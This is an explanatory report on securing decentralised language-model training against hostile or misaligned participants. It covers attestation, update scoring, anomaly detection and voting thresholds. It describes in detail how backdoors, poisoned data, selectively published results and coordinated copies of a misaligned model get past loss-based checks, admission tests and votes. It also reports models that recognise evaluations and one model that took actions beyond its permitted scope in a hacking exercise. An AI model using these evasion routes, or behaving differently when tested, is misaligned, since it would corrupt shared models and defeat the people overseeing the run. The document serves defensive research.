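Hardware attestation checks the program and the environment it runs in instead of the result. Some processors can run software in an encrypted area that the machine's owner isn't supposed to be able to read or alter. When the software starts, the processor measures it and signs the measurement with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. Other participants compare the measurement with the one they expect.

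In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026), who work for Confidential.ai, a company in this field, ran the same jobs with this protection on and off, using a machine with eight B200 processors. With it on, training at 16-bit precision took 11–13% longer, almost entirely because the processors had to encrypt the data they exchanged. At 8-bit precision, one training job took 24% longer. Generating text was 1–3% slower on a well-configured system, but 30–40% slower with some standard software settings.

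Asad and Grunseid did not test whether the protection withstands attacks, and they give no false-alarm rate. They took measurements on only one machine, not in a run over the internet. The protection blocks a fast method of moving data directly between graphics processors in different machines, so larger groups could have more overhead.

Attestation covers every step without repeating any, but everyone must trust the chip's designer, its manufacturer and how they manage their keys. *AViD Workshop 2026* notes that such systems usually offer limited protection against sophisticated physical attacks. This is a particular weakness in decentralised training, where a dishonest participant may have the machine at home. If all twenty agents use chips from one manufacturer, they form one fail-prone set, whatever models they run, because a single leaked key could make every attestation worthless.

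### Scoring an update by its effect on loss

The checks so far require a participant to carry out an exact calculation. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs*, designed a system called Gauntlet that lets participants choose their own methods and pays them for useful updates. A validator applies each update Δ to the shared weights θ on a trial basis and calculates

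score = L(θ, D) − L(θ − βΔ, D),

where L is the model's loss, D is a random sample of data and β sets the size of the trial step. The score is positive if the update reduces the loss.

A participant could get a good score by copying someone else's update. To discourage this, Gauntlet assigns each participant its own data and calculates a second score on a sample of it. An update trained on that data should usually do better on it than on random data, while a copied update should show no consistent difference.

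Scores vary widely from round to round, so Gauntlet combines them into a running ranking. It also runs quick checks for late or badly formatted updates and for copies of the model that are out of sync. Each failed check cuts one part of a participant's rating by a quarter.

Scoring a participant takes only a few passes through the model and no training, but the validator still cannot test everyone. In a run that trained a 1.2-billion-parameter model, the validator scored five participants per round and averaged the updates of the fifteen highest-rated participants. If it scored five of our twenty agents at random each round, an agent would have a 32% chance of going four rounds without a score (0.75⁴). A participant with a good rating could send harmful updates during such a gap.

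Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that the scoring may miss harmful behaviour and that one bad update can get in before its sender's rating falls. They scale all updates to the same size so that no single one dominates. They report no false-alarm rate. Several validators can share the scoring, but in this run the validator with the largest deposit chose the list of contributors and supplied the official checkpoints. The participants therefore had to trust that validator, and a quorum of them could not have overruled it.

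### Covenant-72B

The Covenant-72B run, now complete, used Gauntlet to train a much larger model, with 72.7 billion parameters, on about 1.1 trillion tokens. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes the run as the largest collaborative training run over the internet so far. Anyone could join through a public blockchain without approval, but the organisers expected each participant to have at least eight B200 processors, which excluded most people in practice.

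Each participant trained for 30 steps and calculated its update. To compress the update, the participant divided it into blocks of 4,096 numbers and sent only the 64 largest from each block, using 2 bits for each number and 12 bits for its position. That takes 64 × 14 = 896 bits per block, 146 times fewer than the 131,072 bits for the full block at 32-bit precision. Participants kept most of what they left out and added it to their next update. A round took 20 minutes of training and about 70 seconds of communication.

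The validator scored a subset of the participants in each round and ran quick checks on every participant. It then selected up to twenty updates, and the participants scaled these by the median size before averaging them. On average, 24.4 participants submitted an update in each round and the validator selected 16.9. At least 70 different participants contributed over the whole run.

The next table compares the model with K2 and LLaMA-2-70B, two models of similar size trained in data centres, and with INTELLECT-1, a much smaller decentralised model. The figures are the percentages of questions the models answered correctly when given no worked examples.

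| Test | Covenant-72B | K2 | LLaMA-2-70B | INTELLECT-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 56.8 | 53.8 | 57.4 | 44.8 |
| ARC-Easy | 80.9 | 76.0 | 79.6 | 71.8 |
| PIQA | 81.6 | 82.5 | 82.6 | 77.4 |
| OpenBookQA | 44.0 | 48.0 | 49.4 | 43.8 |
| HellaSwag | 80.6 | 82.9 | 84.3 | 70.3 |
| WinoGrande | 75.9 | 76.4 | 80.4 | 63.3 |
| MMLU | 67.1 | 65.5 | 65.6 | 32.7 |

Covenant-72B is roughly level with K2 and somewhat behind LLaMA-2-70B, which trained on nearly twice as many tokens. Covenant-72B's lead on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, came from a short final phase on higher-quality data that raised its score from 62.5 to 67.1. LLaMA-2-70B dates from 2023, so even matching it wouldn't put the run near the 2026 frontier.

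The result is good evidence that strangers can train a large, useful model together under this kind of screening, but much weaker evidence about sabotage. Lidin and colleagues report no deliberate attacks on the run and no count of malicious participants. The validator left out an average of 7.5 updates per round, but some of those may have been honest but lower in quality, or left out because of the cap of twenty.

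### Checking participants in a split model

When a model is split among participants, they pass intermediate results forwards and gradients backwards. A bad result at one stage can corrupt every later stage and make honest participants there look faulty. Repeating all the work to check it would use half the available computing power.

SENTINEL instead looks for unusual results. Trusted verifiers between the stages keep a running average of what each stage sends and measure how far each new result lies from it in four ways, including the share of numbers whose sign has flipped. They automatically adjust the limits on these measures to keep false alarms near a chosen rate, such as below 1%. A participant that exceeds a limit five times is removed, though a long run of normal results cancels earlier violations. An extreme result leads to an immediate ban.

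Dolatabadi and colleagues tested more than 75 attack setups. Most used a model of 0.6 billion parameters and 128 participants, and made a quarter or three eighths of the participants at each attacked stage malicious. SENTINEL generally caught damaging attacks more often than weak ones. For example, when attackers sent zeros instead of their intermediate results, the final loss without SENTINEL was 11.76, compared with 3.82 in normal training. With SENTINEL, which removed all the attackers after an average of 6.5 steps, the final loss was 3.81.

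The check completely missed some attacks on gradients, including one that reversed the sign of every gradient and another that flipped 1% of the signs at random. The second attack raised the loss from 3.82 to 3.99, which increases perplexity by about 19%, though Dolatabadi and colleagues describe the effect of undetected attacks as limited.

False alarms were also more common in some tests than the 1% target might suggest. SENTINEL found 92% of attackers when they used a mixture of methods, but about one in six of the participants it flagged was honest. In one test with a larger model, 62.5% of flagged participants were honest.

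SENTINEL depends on trusted verifiers, an initial period without attacks and an honest majority at every stage. In the earlier example of five stages with four agents each, six Byzantine agents leave at least one stage without an honest majority. Random assignment to stages helps only in larger groups. A formula in the paper gives a 95% guarantee of an honest majority at every stage when up to 19 of 256 participants in sixteen stages are malicious. It gives no such guarantee for the 128 participants in the main tests.

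Coordinated attacks are also harder to detect. In most of the main tests, only a quarter of the malicious participants were active at once. SENTINEL remained effective with up to 60% of them acting together, but false alarms rose sharply above that level. Copies of one misaligned model might exceed it, since they might all act together.

### What a passed check certifies

Recomputation, refereeing, fingerprints and attestation test whether the stated computation ran on the stated input. Their evidence covers only the sampled work and is only as reliable as the people and hardware behind the check. Gauntlet instead tests whether an update reduced the loss on a sample of data, and SENTINEL tests whether a result resembles recent ones.

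Passing the check is no evidence that the data, the training objective or the agent's choices were good. Suppose family A's eight agents choose the same flawed dataset and train on it exactly as the protocol requires. An honest checker from family C that repeats their work will get the same updates and must pass them.

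## Damage from participants that follow the protocol

Family A's flawed dataset passes every check because the protocol specifies how to compute an update but leaves the choice of data to the agents. An agent with its own aims can exploit any such choice without sending an invalid message or making a false calculation.

### Choices that no check covers

The choices open to an agent that follows the protocol depend on the type of run. In a DiLoCo run, an agent may select or filter its training text. In reinforcement learning, it writes the sample answers the model learns from. In a project such as autoresearch@home, it decides which experiments to try and which results to publish.

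Selective publication alone can mislead an honest group. Suppose an agent wants the others to adopt a change that has no effect on the loss, such as a switch to a dataset it controls. It runs the changed script with twenty seeds and publishes only the best result. If the variation of 0.002 between seeds in autoresearch@home is a standard deviation, the best of twenty runs will on average beat the mean by 1.87 × 0.002, or about 0.0037. That is nearly as large as the gain of 0.004 that the project's agents found by changing the starting weights. Anyone who reruns the script with the published seed will get the reported loss, so the others would have to rerun it with new seeds to discover that the gain was luck.

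A backdoor does more lasting damage. It is behaviour that a model has been trained to show only when a particular trigger, such as an unusual word, is present. Ordinary test questions don't contain the trigger, so the model seems normal. Researchers measure a backdoor by its attack success rate, the share of prompts containing the trigger that produce the behaviour the attacker wanted.

### One hostile participant in four

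In *Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training*, Ersoy, Blagoev and colleagues (2026) split a billion-parameter model into four stages and gave the attacker one of the two middle stages. Post-training comes after a model has learned from general text, and teaches it to follow instructions or work in a particular field, in this case finance. The attacker could not read the training text, because the middle stages receive only numbers from their neighbours, but it still planted a backdoor that made the model answer dangerous requests.

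After training without an attack, the model responded safely to 80% of dangerous requests. After the attack, it responded safely to only 6% of those that included the trigger. The loss on held-back finance data barely changed, so the usual measure of progress did not reveal the attack. After Ersoy and colleagues gave the model further safety training, the backdoor still worked on about 60% of dangerous requests, although the same training erased a cruder version.

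This attacker sends well-formed messages on time, but it breaks a rule by altering its stage's weights in ways that don't follow from the training data. Recomputing its steps might therefore expose it, if another participant has the same weights and inputs.

An attacker in reinforcement learning doesn't need to touch any weights. Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen (2025), in *Hail to the Thief*, studied groups of four participants, one of them hostile, that shared their sample answers. They used GRPO, a common method of reinforcement learning that calculates how far each answer's score lies above or below the average for the same question:

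advantage = (score − average score) / standard deviation of the scores.

Suppose four of twelve answers are correct and score 1, while the others score 0. The average is 0.33 and the standard deviation is 0.47, so each correct answer has an advantage of 1.41. Training makes every token in those answers more likely, in proportion to this number. The scoring program usually checks only the format and the final result, so an irrelevant or harmful passage in a correct answer is reinforced as strongly as the reasoning.

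Blagoev and colleagues tested four kinds of unwanted behaviour, using models of 1.5 billion parameters:

- An irrelevant phrase appeared in almost 100% of the honest participants' answers after about 40 training steps.
- A false sum (two and two make five) reached a success rate of about 90%.
- Code that loads a software library chosen by the attacker appeared in more than half of the programming answers.
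- Needless length more than doubled the number of tokens per answer.

The attacker's answers were designed to earn full marks, so the score that training tries to raise would not have revealed them.

The effect of reducing the share of hostile answers depended on how the group divided the questions. The irrelevant phrase failed to spread at very low shares when everyone answered the same questions, but the false sum spread almost as well with fewer attackers when each participant chose its own. This was because an attacker wrote all the answers to the questions it picked. *INTELLECT-2* assigned questions with a formula, so participants could not choose them, but they still wrote the answers.

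One defence used the shared model to check whether each token was among the 50 most likely at that point. It stopped the irrelevant phrase and the software library. It did not stop the false sum, probably because the model sometimes makes that mistake. It also did not stop the long answers, which the model had written. The other defence used a separate model with 14 billion parameters to judge every answer. It also stopped the phrase and the library completely, but the false sum spread for about 50 steps before the honest models unlearned it. Long answers still got through. A cap on length would limit them, but some good answers need to be long.

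The judge also rejected about a quarter of a set of good, honest answers. A bigger judge was not reliably better. The 32-billion-parameter judge accepted 37% of the answers that contained the irrelevant phrase, compared with 3.75% for the 14-billion-parameter judge. None of the attackers tried to fool the defences, so these results probably overstate how well the defences work.

If a run required all participants to use the same model with public seeds, exact recomputation would expose any answer that the model did not generate as specified. But some runs let participants use different models or write answers in their own way. In those runs, a correct answer that contains a harmful passage is a valid contribution, and there is no specified output to compare it with.

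### Neighbours that test and vote

*Backdoor Mitigation in Decentralized LLM Fine-Tuning* (Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues, 2026) studied a larger group, with sixteen participants and one attacker. Each participant used LoRA to train an adapter (a small set of additional weights) on private data. In each of 24 rounds, participants sent their adapters to three neighbours and averaged the ones they received. The attacker took part in every round as required, but 600 of its training examples taught the model to refuse harmless requests that contained a trigger word. Those examples were 1% to 2% of all examples in the run.

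By the last three rounds, the attacker's neighbours refused between 48% and 63% of requests containing the trigger, depending on the model and dataset. They had never trained on a poisoned example, yet they passed the backdoor on to their neighbours. In the setting that Biswas and colleagues followed round by round, the backdoor had almost no visible effect for the first ten rounds, and then refusals rose steeply. The loss on ordinary held-back examples stayed within 0.011 of the loss in a run that excluded the attacker, and in two of the four settings it was slightly lower with the backdoor.

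Their defence, CHORUS, examines how an adapter behaves before anyone averages it:

1. Each receiver gives the adapter 30 prompts that include an example of a refusal. A backdoored adapter copies the refusal much more readily than a clean one, even when the prompt contains a different trigger word. The receiver flags the adapter if it refuses more than 25% of the time.
2. The receivers share their results and reject the adapter if a majority of them flagged it.
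3. They also collect phrases that the adapter tends to repeat, and each receiver tests whether the adapter has memorised any of them.
4. A receiver rejects the adapter if either the vote or its own memorisation test goes against it. It stops using neighbours that fail repeatedly, but rechecks them from time to time.

The memorisation test calculates, for a phrase y,

Δ(y) = average of [log p(y | a prompt that shows y) − log p(y | a prompt that doesn't)],

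where p is the probability that the adapter produces y, and the logarithms are divided by the phrase's length. Showing a new phrase to a model makes it much more likely to repeat that phrase, but has little effect if the model has already memorised it. The receiver compares Δ for the adapter with Δ for its own adapter, and rejects the sender if the ratio is below 0.1. In one case, the receiver's own Δ for the attacker's refusal phrase was 1.07 and the attacker's was −0.08, a ratio of −0.07.

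CHORUS cut the average attack success rate among the attacker's neighbours to at most 2.2%. It rejected every backdoored adapter in the main experiments and at most 4.7% of honest ones. Each of its tests missed 8% to 10% of the attacker's adapters when used alone. For comparison, Biswas and colleagues adapted an earlier method that, like much of robust aggregation, looks for updates that differ from the rest. It missed up to a quarter of the attacker's adapters and rejected more than a third of the honest ones.

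Biswas and colleagues also tried an attacker that trained to evade the copying test. By round 15 the copying test alone would have readmitted the attacker, but the memorisation test still caught it. This result comes from a single run.

The tests detect only refusals, so they wouldn't find a backdoor that makes a model answer dangerous requests, as in the experiment by Ersoy and colleagues. They also make a run take three to four times as long. And they assume that the receiver's own adapter is clean, so if the backdoor came with the shared base model, the receiver would have memorised the same phrase and would discard that phrase as harmless.

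The vote requires an honest majority among every participant's neighbours, which is harder to guarantee than an honest majority overall. Suppose six of our twenty agents are hostile and each agent has three neighbours chosen at random. An honest agent then has a 22% chance that at least two of them are hostile, so about three of the fourteen honest agents would have a hostile majority among their neighbours. If all eight agents of family A are hostile instead, the chance for each agent in B and C rises to 38%.

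### Why a one-third cap is the wrong measure

In all three experiments, the number of attackers was within the one-third bound.

| Experiment | Attackers | Faults the bound allows | Measured harm | What the usual metric showed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ersoy and colleagues | 1 of 4 | 1 | Safe replies to dangerous requests fell from 80% to 6% with the trigger | Almost no change in validation loss |
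| Blagoev and colleagues | 1 of 4 | 1 | Unwanted content in more than 50% to almost 100% of answers, or answers more than twice as long | Hostile answers designed to earn full marks |
| Biswas and colleagues | 1 of 16 | 5 | Neighbours refused 48–63% of harmless requests with the trigger | Loss within 0.011 of a run without the attacker |

None of this contradicts the theorem. The bound limits how many participants can stop the honest ones from agreeing, whereas these attackers want everyone to agree. If the twenty agents vote on a checkpoint that contains a backdoor, a working protocol will give all of them the same backdoored model. (He and Yu's distinction between compliance and sound judgement applies to the voters as well.)

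The harm also does not depend mainly on the share of the data that an attacker controls. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a study by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. The bigger models trained on more text, up to 260 billion tokens. Some of the documents planted a backdoor that made the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 such documents, but not with 100.

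The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. If twenty agents supplied equal shares of that text, each would contribute 13 billion tokens, about 31,000 times as much as the attack needs. One hostile agent could therefore carry out the attack while keeping more than 99.99% of its share clean.

Adding honest agents barely helps. Under the one-third bound, a run with 200 agents could tolerate 66 Byzantine ones, but a single agent would still supply over 3,000 times the necessary 420,000 tokens. The run would need about 620,000 participants to reduce each agent's share to that amount.

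Inspecting a sample of the data doesn't help much either. If all documents were the same length as the poisoned ones, one agent's share would hold about 7.7 million of them. A checker that read 10,000 at random would have a 28% chance of seeing at least one of the 250 poisoned documents. For a 95% chance, it would have to read about 93,000. It would also have to recognise a poisoned document. Gibberish is easy to spot, but other harmful training text may look ordinary.

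The comparison has limits. Souly and colleagues trained each model in one place, so they did not test whether averaging with nineteen clean updates would weaken the backdoor. In the experiment by Biswas and colleagues, a backdoor spread through plain averaging, but poisoned examples made up a much larger share of the total. Teaching a model more complex behaviour than gibberish may take more poisoned documents. Further training on clean text gradually weakened a similar backdoor that made a model switch from English to German. Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors survive realistic safety training.

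Evidence on that last question is mixed. The backdoor planted by Ersoy and colleagues partly survived safety training. But in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor while the model was learning from example replies, and found that clean training on human preferences in the next phase reduced its success to nearly zero.

In the same study, however, the backdoor came back when the attacker also poisoned a small part of the preference data. With one method of preference training (DPO), poisoning 0.5% of the refusal examples in the earlier phase (about 22 examples) and at most 1% of the preference data was enough for nearly 100% success. With another method (PPO), poisoning both phases worked, but poisoning either one alone achieved little.

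An organiser who tests each participant's contribution separately could therefore find them all harmless and still end up with a backdoored model. Copies of one misaligned model are well placed to cause this, since two of them could make matching choices in different phases without exchanging a message.

### Traits that copies can pass on

Copies may also influence a shared model unintentionally. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported an effect they called subliminal learning, in which one model picks up a trait from another through data that has nothing to do with the trait. Their basic experiment has four steps:

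1. A "teacher" model receives an instruction to love cats, for example.
2. It continues lists of random numbers, and a filter removes anything except numbers and separators.
3. A "student" model trains on the lists without seeing the instruction.
4. The researchers ask the student for its favourite animal, and it names cats more often than before.

Cloud and colleagues found the effect when teacher and student shared a base model, but generally not when their base models differed. One explanation is that making one token more likely in a model also shifts the probabilities of unrelated tokens. Copies of the same model share these links between tokens, so a student that learns the teacher's numbers can also acquire its preference.

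Suppose the twenty agents are improving a model that has the same base as family A. Training data written by A's eight agents could then pass on a trait that comparable data from B or C would not. Nobody reading the data would find anything wrong with it, and the agents could pass the trait on without knowing it. Since all eight have the same trait, they would push the model in the same direction without coordinating.

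The effect is fragile, though. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that it disappears when training changes all of a model's weights instead of a LoRA adapter. Even with LoRA, it depends on the adapter's size and on the surrounding text. In one series of tests, a Qwen model that normally named the wolf in 9% of its answers was trained on numbers from a teacher that favoured wolves. It then named the wolf in up to 50% of its answers when the test used the same standing instructions as the training, but in only about 13% without them. The paper found no effect in Llama 3.1.

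This is good news for a DiLoCo run that trains every weight, but joint training with adapters, as in Hyperspace's run with 32 machines, is more exposed. The question remains open for some commercial models, because Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's models, and OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works. These tests also mostly used harmless preferences, such as favourite animals, so they are weak evidence about whether copies would pass on misaligned aims during a real run.

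### Why tests at admission cannot confirm alignment

Admitting only aligned agents would prevent most of these problems, but no available test can confirm that an agent is aligned. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, states that developers cannot yet guarantee that AI agents will always behave as intended.

Researchers planted the backdoors in the experiments above, so the results show how much harm a hostile participant can do, but not how often a misaligned agent would choose to do it. There is some evidence that models overstep limits without such preparation. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 took actions outside the permitted scope in 9 of 43 runs of a hacking exercise, and that these affected real people and organisations. The testers had given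 the model internet access and switched off some safeguards, so the 21% rate doesn't carry over to a training run.

Tests can cover only a small part of what an agent will meet. A model that misbehaves in one situation in a thousand has a 74% chance of passing 300 randomly chosen tests (0.999³⁰⁰), but would misbehave about five times in a run of 5,000 decisions. A backdoor is even harder to detect, because tests can reveal it only if one of them happens to contain the trigger. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) describes a similar weakness in the company's assessment, which is that misalignment that appears only in certain contexts may be harder to find, and more harmful, than Anthropic expects.

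Models also increasingly recognise tests, and a model that suspects it is being tested may behave better than it otherwise would. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a LessWrong post, quotes Anthropic's figures. In 43% of the transcripts from an automated audit of Claude Mythos 5.2, signs inside the model linked awareness of being tested to a specific choice it made. For three earlier models, the figure was between 32% and 36%. The post points out that Anthropic says little about how, or how much, the awareness changed the model's behaviour. In many of those cases, the awareness might have made no difference to safety.

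The effect on the organiser's risk can be large. Take the earlier assumption that each model family has an independent 5% chance of being misaligned, and suppose that aligned models always pass the admission test. If half of misaligned models fail it, the chance that a family which passed is misaligned falls to

(0.05 × 0.5) / (0.05 × 0.5 + 0.95) = 2.6%.

If misaligned models recognise the test and 90% of them pass, a model that passes still has a 4.5% chance of being misaligned. For the run with families of eight, six and six, the better test would reduce the chance of more than six misaligned agents from 5.2% to 2.6%, but the weaker one would reduce it only to 4.7%. Repeating the weaker test on all eight agents of family A adds little, because if one copy passes by recognising the test, the others probably will too.

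The organiser can keep watching agents after admitting them, often by using one model to review another's actions and written reasoning. This can catch behaviour the admission test missed, but it is becoming less dependable. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make such monitoring possible are weakening in the newest models, some faster than they had expected.

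## Setting a voting threshold when voters share mistakes

Admission tests and monitoring cannot guarantee that an agent is aligned, so the agents' votes have to catch some of what they miss. After the routine checks, the agents vote on whether to adopt an update or switch to a new training recipe, such as a different dataset. The usual quorum of fourteen prevents six Byzantine agents from splitting the run, but fourteen agents that follow the protocol can still approve a backdoored update if they all overlook the same flaw.

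*The Honest Quorum Problem*, which is also by He and Yu, offers a way to set the quorum size q that allows for shared mistakes. In this model, a proposal is valid if it meets the run's real requirements, such as improving the model without adding a backdoor, whether or not anyone can check this directly. Agents that follow the protocol can misjudge a proposal in two directions, so the model adds two numbers to f:

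- **e** is the largest number of compliant agents expected to approve the same invalid proposal.
- **u** is the largest number of compliant agents whose support for a valid proposal may be missing, because they reject it, abstain, answer too late or send an unusable vote.

Neither e nor u includes Byzantine agents, which f already covers. The organiser chooses a small probability δ and sets e to the smallest number for which the chance of more than e wrong approvals is at most δ. The organiser sets u in the same way, using a second probability ε. The same eight copies can count towards both e and u, since e concerns bad proposals and u concerns good ones.

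### Three conditions on the threshold

Each condition comes from a worst case. When a bad proposal comes up, all f Byzantine agents may vote for it and e compliant agents may approve it by mistake. The threshold has to be higher than their combined votes:

q > f + e (validity).

When two conflicting proposals come up, the usual overlap of more than f agents between quorums is enough, because a compliant agent votes only once, however poor its judgement:

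2q − n > f (agreement).

When a good proposal comes up, the Byzantine agents may withhold their votes and u compliant votes may be missing. The remaining agents have to be enough to pass it:

q ≤ n − f − u (progress).

When the limits are whole numbers, a whole number q can satisfy all three conditions only if n > 2f + e + u and n > 3f + 2u. If e and u are both zero, the second inequality becomes n > 3f, the ordinary one-third bound. Agreement is certain as long as no more than f agents are Byzantine. Validity and progress also depend on the estimates of e and u, which both hold with probability at least 1 − δ − ε.

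In the earlier design for twenty agents with f = 6, q = 14 is the only threshold that satisfies both agreement and progress, and only if u = 0. Validity then requires e to be at most seven. If family A's eight agents all miss the same flaw and six Byzantine agents vote with them, the bad update gets exactly the fourteen votes it needs to pass. An organiser who wants protection against shared mistakes has to plan for fewer Byzantine agents or add participants.

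### What a vote count cannot establish

He and Yu prove that no threshold can by itself show that a proposal is valid. Their proof covers any voting rule that depends only on who voted and how. Agents could cast the same set of accepted votes in two runs, one where the proposed checkpoint is sound and one where it contains a backdoor that every voter missed. Because the votes are the same, the rule would approve the checkpoint in both runs, even if it required all twenty votes.

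The decision therefore needs support from something besides the votes. This could be an exact check, a trusted verifier, independent evidence about the proposal, or a justified limit, such as e, on how many voters will make the same mistake.

A second proof covers voters that are copies of the same model. Suppose some event makes every copy approve the same bad proposal, and the copies have enough votes for a quorum. The proposal passes whenever the event occurs, so the chance of a bad approval is at least the chance of the event. Adding copies doesn't make the event less likely. The same reasoning applies to any cause that all the voters share, such as shared test data that doesn't reveal a flaw.

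Correlated votes are sometimes less harmful than this. *Odds Law* (2026), a theoretical paper on combining unreliable judgements, separates two cases. If shared causes make voters less accurate but still more likely to be right than wrong, a majority vote still finds the right answer but needs more voters to do so. If a shared cause makes each voter more likely to be wrong than right, the majority will almost certainly be wrong, and adding voters makes an error even more likely.

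Average error rates and correlations aren't enough to tell which case applies. *SoK* (2026), a survey of decentralised infrastructure for AI agents, considers voters who each err with probability p and whose errors have pairwise correlation ρ. It proves that these two numbers can't guarantee a majority error rate below ρp, however many voters there are. A group reaches this limit if its members all copy a single judgement with probability ρ and otherwise judge independently. In such a group, with p = 5% and ρ = 0.4, the majority is wrong at least 2% of the time, even with a million voters.

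### Thresholds for the twenty agents

In the run with families of eight, six and six agents, suppose the organiser plans for f = 2 and u = 2. Agreement requires 2q − 20 > 2, so q must be at least 12. Progress requires q ≤ 20 − 2 − 2, so q can be at most 16. If all eight agents in family A approve a bad update and the two Byzantine agents join them, the update gets ten votes and fails at any threshold from 12 to 16.

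If families A and B both miss the flaw, e is 14 and validity requires q to be at least 17. That is above the limit for progress, so no threshold works. Families B and C have only twelve agents together, so a threshold of 15 or 16 withstands a mistake that they share, but a lower one does not.

| Threshold q | Families whose shared mistake passes a bad update | The same, if two Byzantine agents help | Largest u that still allows progress with f = 2 |
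|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Any two | Any two | 6 |
| 14 | A with B or C | Any two | 4 |
| 16 | Only all three | A with B or C | 2 |

Family A can stall the run by wrongly refusing good updates, even though it could not corrupt the run by wrongly approving bad ones. If its eight agents refuse good updates, u is 8 and progress requires q ≤ 10, but agreement still requires q ≥ 12. With q = 12, the twelve agents of B and C can pass an update only if they all vote for it, so a single Byzantine agent among them could block it.

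All of this assumes that A's agents vote only once. If they might also equivocate, they count as Byzantine for every purpose. He and Yu give a cautious rule for this case, n ≥ 3(f + e) + 1, which requires 3 × (2 + 8) + 1 = 31 participants. The eleven newcomers can't be copies of A, because more copies would increase e. The rule also leaves out u, and allowing for two missing votes among the other agents raises the requirement to 35, with a quorum of 23.

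If the organiser knew that A was the family at risk, it could stop counting A's votes. The other twelve agents could then decide with f = 2, u = 2 and a quorum of eight. The organiser needs the larger numbers because it treats every vote alike without knowing which agents will fail.

### Weighing bad approvals against lost updates

Between 12 and 16, the best threshold depends on what each kind of mistake costs. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, choose the threshold that minimises

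(chance of rejecting a good proposal) + κ × (chance of accepting a bad one),

where κ is the odds that a proposal is bad, multiplied by how much worse it is to accept a bad one than to reject a good one. If one proposal in 21 is bad, the odds are 1 to 20. If accepting it would do 100 times as much damage as rejecting a good proposal, κ is 5. A higher κ never lowers the best threshold. In a training run, a rejected update usually costs one round of work while a backdoor may be permanent, which favours 16 over 12.

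Li and Hai collected 174,384 votes from 28 language models on four tasks, such as deciding whether a program was correct or whether evidence supported a claim. They used half of the items to estimate error rates and correlations, and the other half to test the chosen thresholds. Choosing thresholds to minimise loss, while assuming independent errors, reduced the average loss by 12.9% compared with simple majority voting. Taking the correlations into account changed the chosen threshold in 41% of cases and increased the reduction to 15.7%, so most of the benefit came from weighing the losses.

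Repeated votes from one model were nearly worthless. Each vote in their theory comes from a hidden score, and the median correlation between the scores of two samples from the same model was 1.00. Between the openly available models of different families, it was about 0.6. For a large group of voters that are each right with probability p, the error rate of a majority approaches

Φ(−Φ⁻¹(p)/√ρ),

where Φ(x) is the chance that a standard normal variable is below x. With p = 0.8 and ρ = 0.6, the limit is about 14%, compared with 20% for a single voter. These were ordinary errors on benchmark questions, so the figures don't cover models that want a bad proposal to pass.

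Li and Hai also show that unanimous approval can be weaker evidence that a proposal is good than a split vote, when voters' errors are more strongly correlated on bad proposals than on good ones. For example, suppose each of twenty agents approves a good update with probability 90%, independently of the others. On a bad update, there is a 5% chance that a shared blind spot makes all twenty approve, and otherwise each approves independently with probability 20%. A good update gets all twenty votes only 12% of the time. If half of all updates are bad, one with unanimous support has a 29% chance of being bad, while one with seventeen votes is almost certainly good. The organiser shouldn't reject unanimous proposals, because hostile agents could then cast a few votes against their own update to avoid rejection. But it is reasonable to check unanimous proposals independently.

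### Estimating how many voters will err together

He and Yu propose estimating e and u before the run. The organiser gives the agents a set of proposals whose validity it already knows, counts the wrong approvals on each bad one, and sets e near the highest counts, with a margin for chance. Small values of δ require many tests. If the count never exceeds e on 299 randomly chosen bad proposals, the organiser can be 95% confident that the chance of exceeding it is below 1%. Showing with the same confidence that the chance is below one in a million would take about three million bad proposals.

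He and Yu report no experiments with this method, and their only worked example uses invented numbers for seven voters with f = 1. With seven copies of one model, e is 5 and u is 2, so validity requires a threshold of seven votes, but progress allows at most four. With a mixture of models, e falls to 2 and u to 1, and a threshold of five works.

Their earlier paper, *Semantic Quorum Assurance*, does test diversity. A panel of two, four or seven models reviews each proposed change to a cloud system, with more reviewers for riskier changes. The models have different roles, such as security auditor or database administrator. The system weights their votes by past reliability, and some roles can veto a change. On 120 unsafe test scenarios, each run five times, the panel approved 0.3% of the changes, or about two of the 600 runs. A single model approved 18.5%, and a panel of copies of one model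 approved 21.0%.

Some of the gap between the two panels may reflect ability rather than diversity, because the copies were all of a small, fast model, while the diverse panel could draw on two frontier models. The scenarios were synthetic and included no machine-learning training. In a simulation that made the diverse panel's failures fully correlated, its rate of unsafe approvals rose to 8.4%. The result supports using different models, but it doesn't provide a value of e for a training run.

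A more basic problem is that e is estimated from past behaviour. It is useful only if agents vote in the run as they did in the tests, and models increasingly recognise tests. A misaligned family could reject every flawed test update and later approve one that suits its aims. An attacker can also look for weaknesses after the tests. If a hundred bad proposals each have an independent 1% chance of getting more than e wrong approvals, there is a 63% chance that at least one will.

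If only family A has a hidden flaw, the agreement condition limits the damage from underestimating e. When f = 2, the condition requires q ≥ 12, so the run withstands up to nine wrong approvals even if the organiser estimates e as zero. Underestimating e would matter if A had twelve agents, because if tests suggested e = 2 and the organiser chose q = 12, A could pass a bad update without any help. It would also matter if A and B had the same hidden flaw. The agreement condition does not protect against a wrong estimate of u, so eight agents that approved good updates in tests could still stall the run by refusing them later.

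He and Yu recommend repeating the tests about every 30 days and whenever a model, prompt or tool changes. They also recommend testing with new kinds of task and deliberately misleading evidence. These measures can detect a model whose judgement has drifted, but they are less effective against a model that recognises tests, because it can behave well in each new round. For an adversary that adapts, He and Yu replace the average estimate with a worst-case limit, or increase f to include the voters the adversary might influence.

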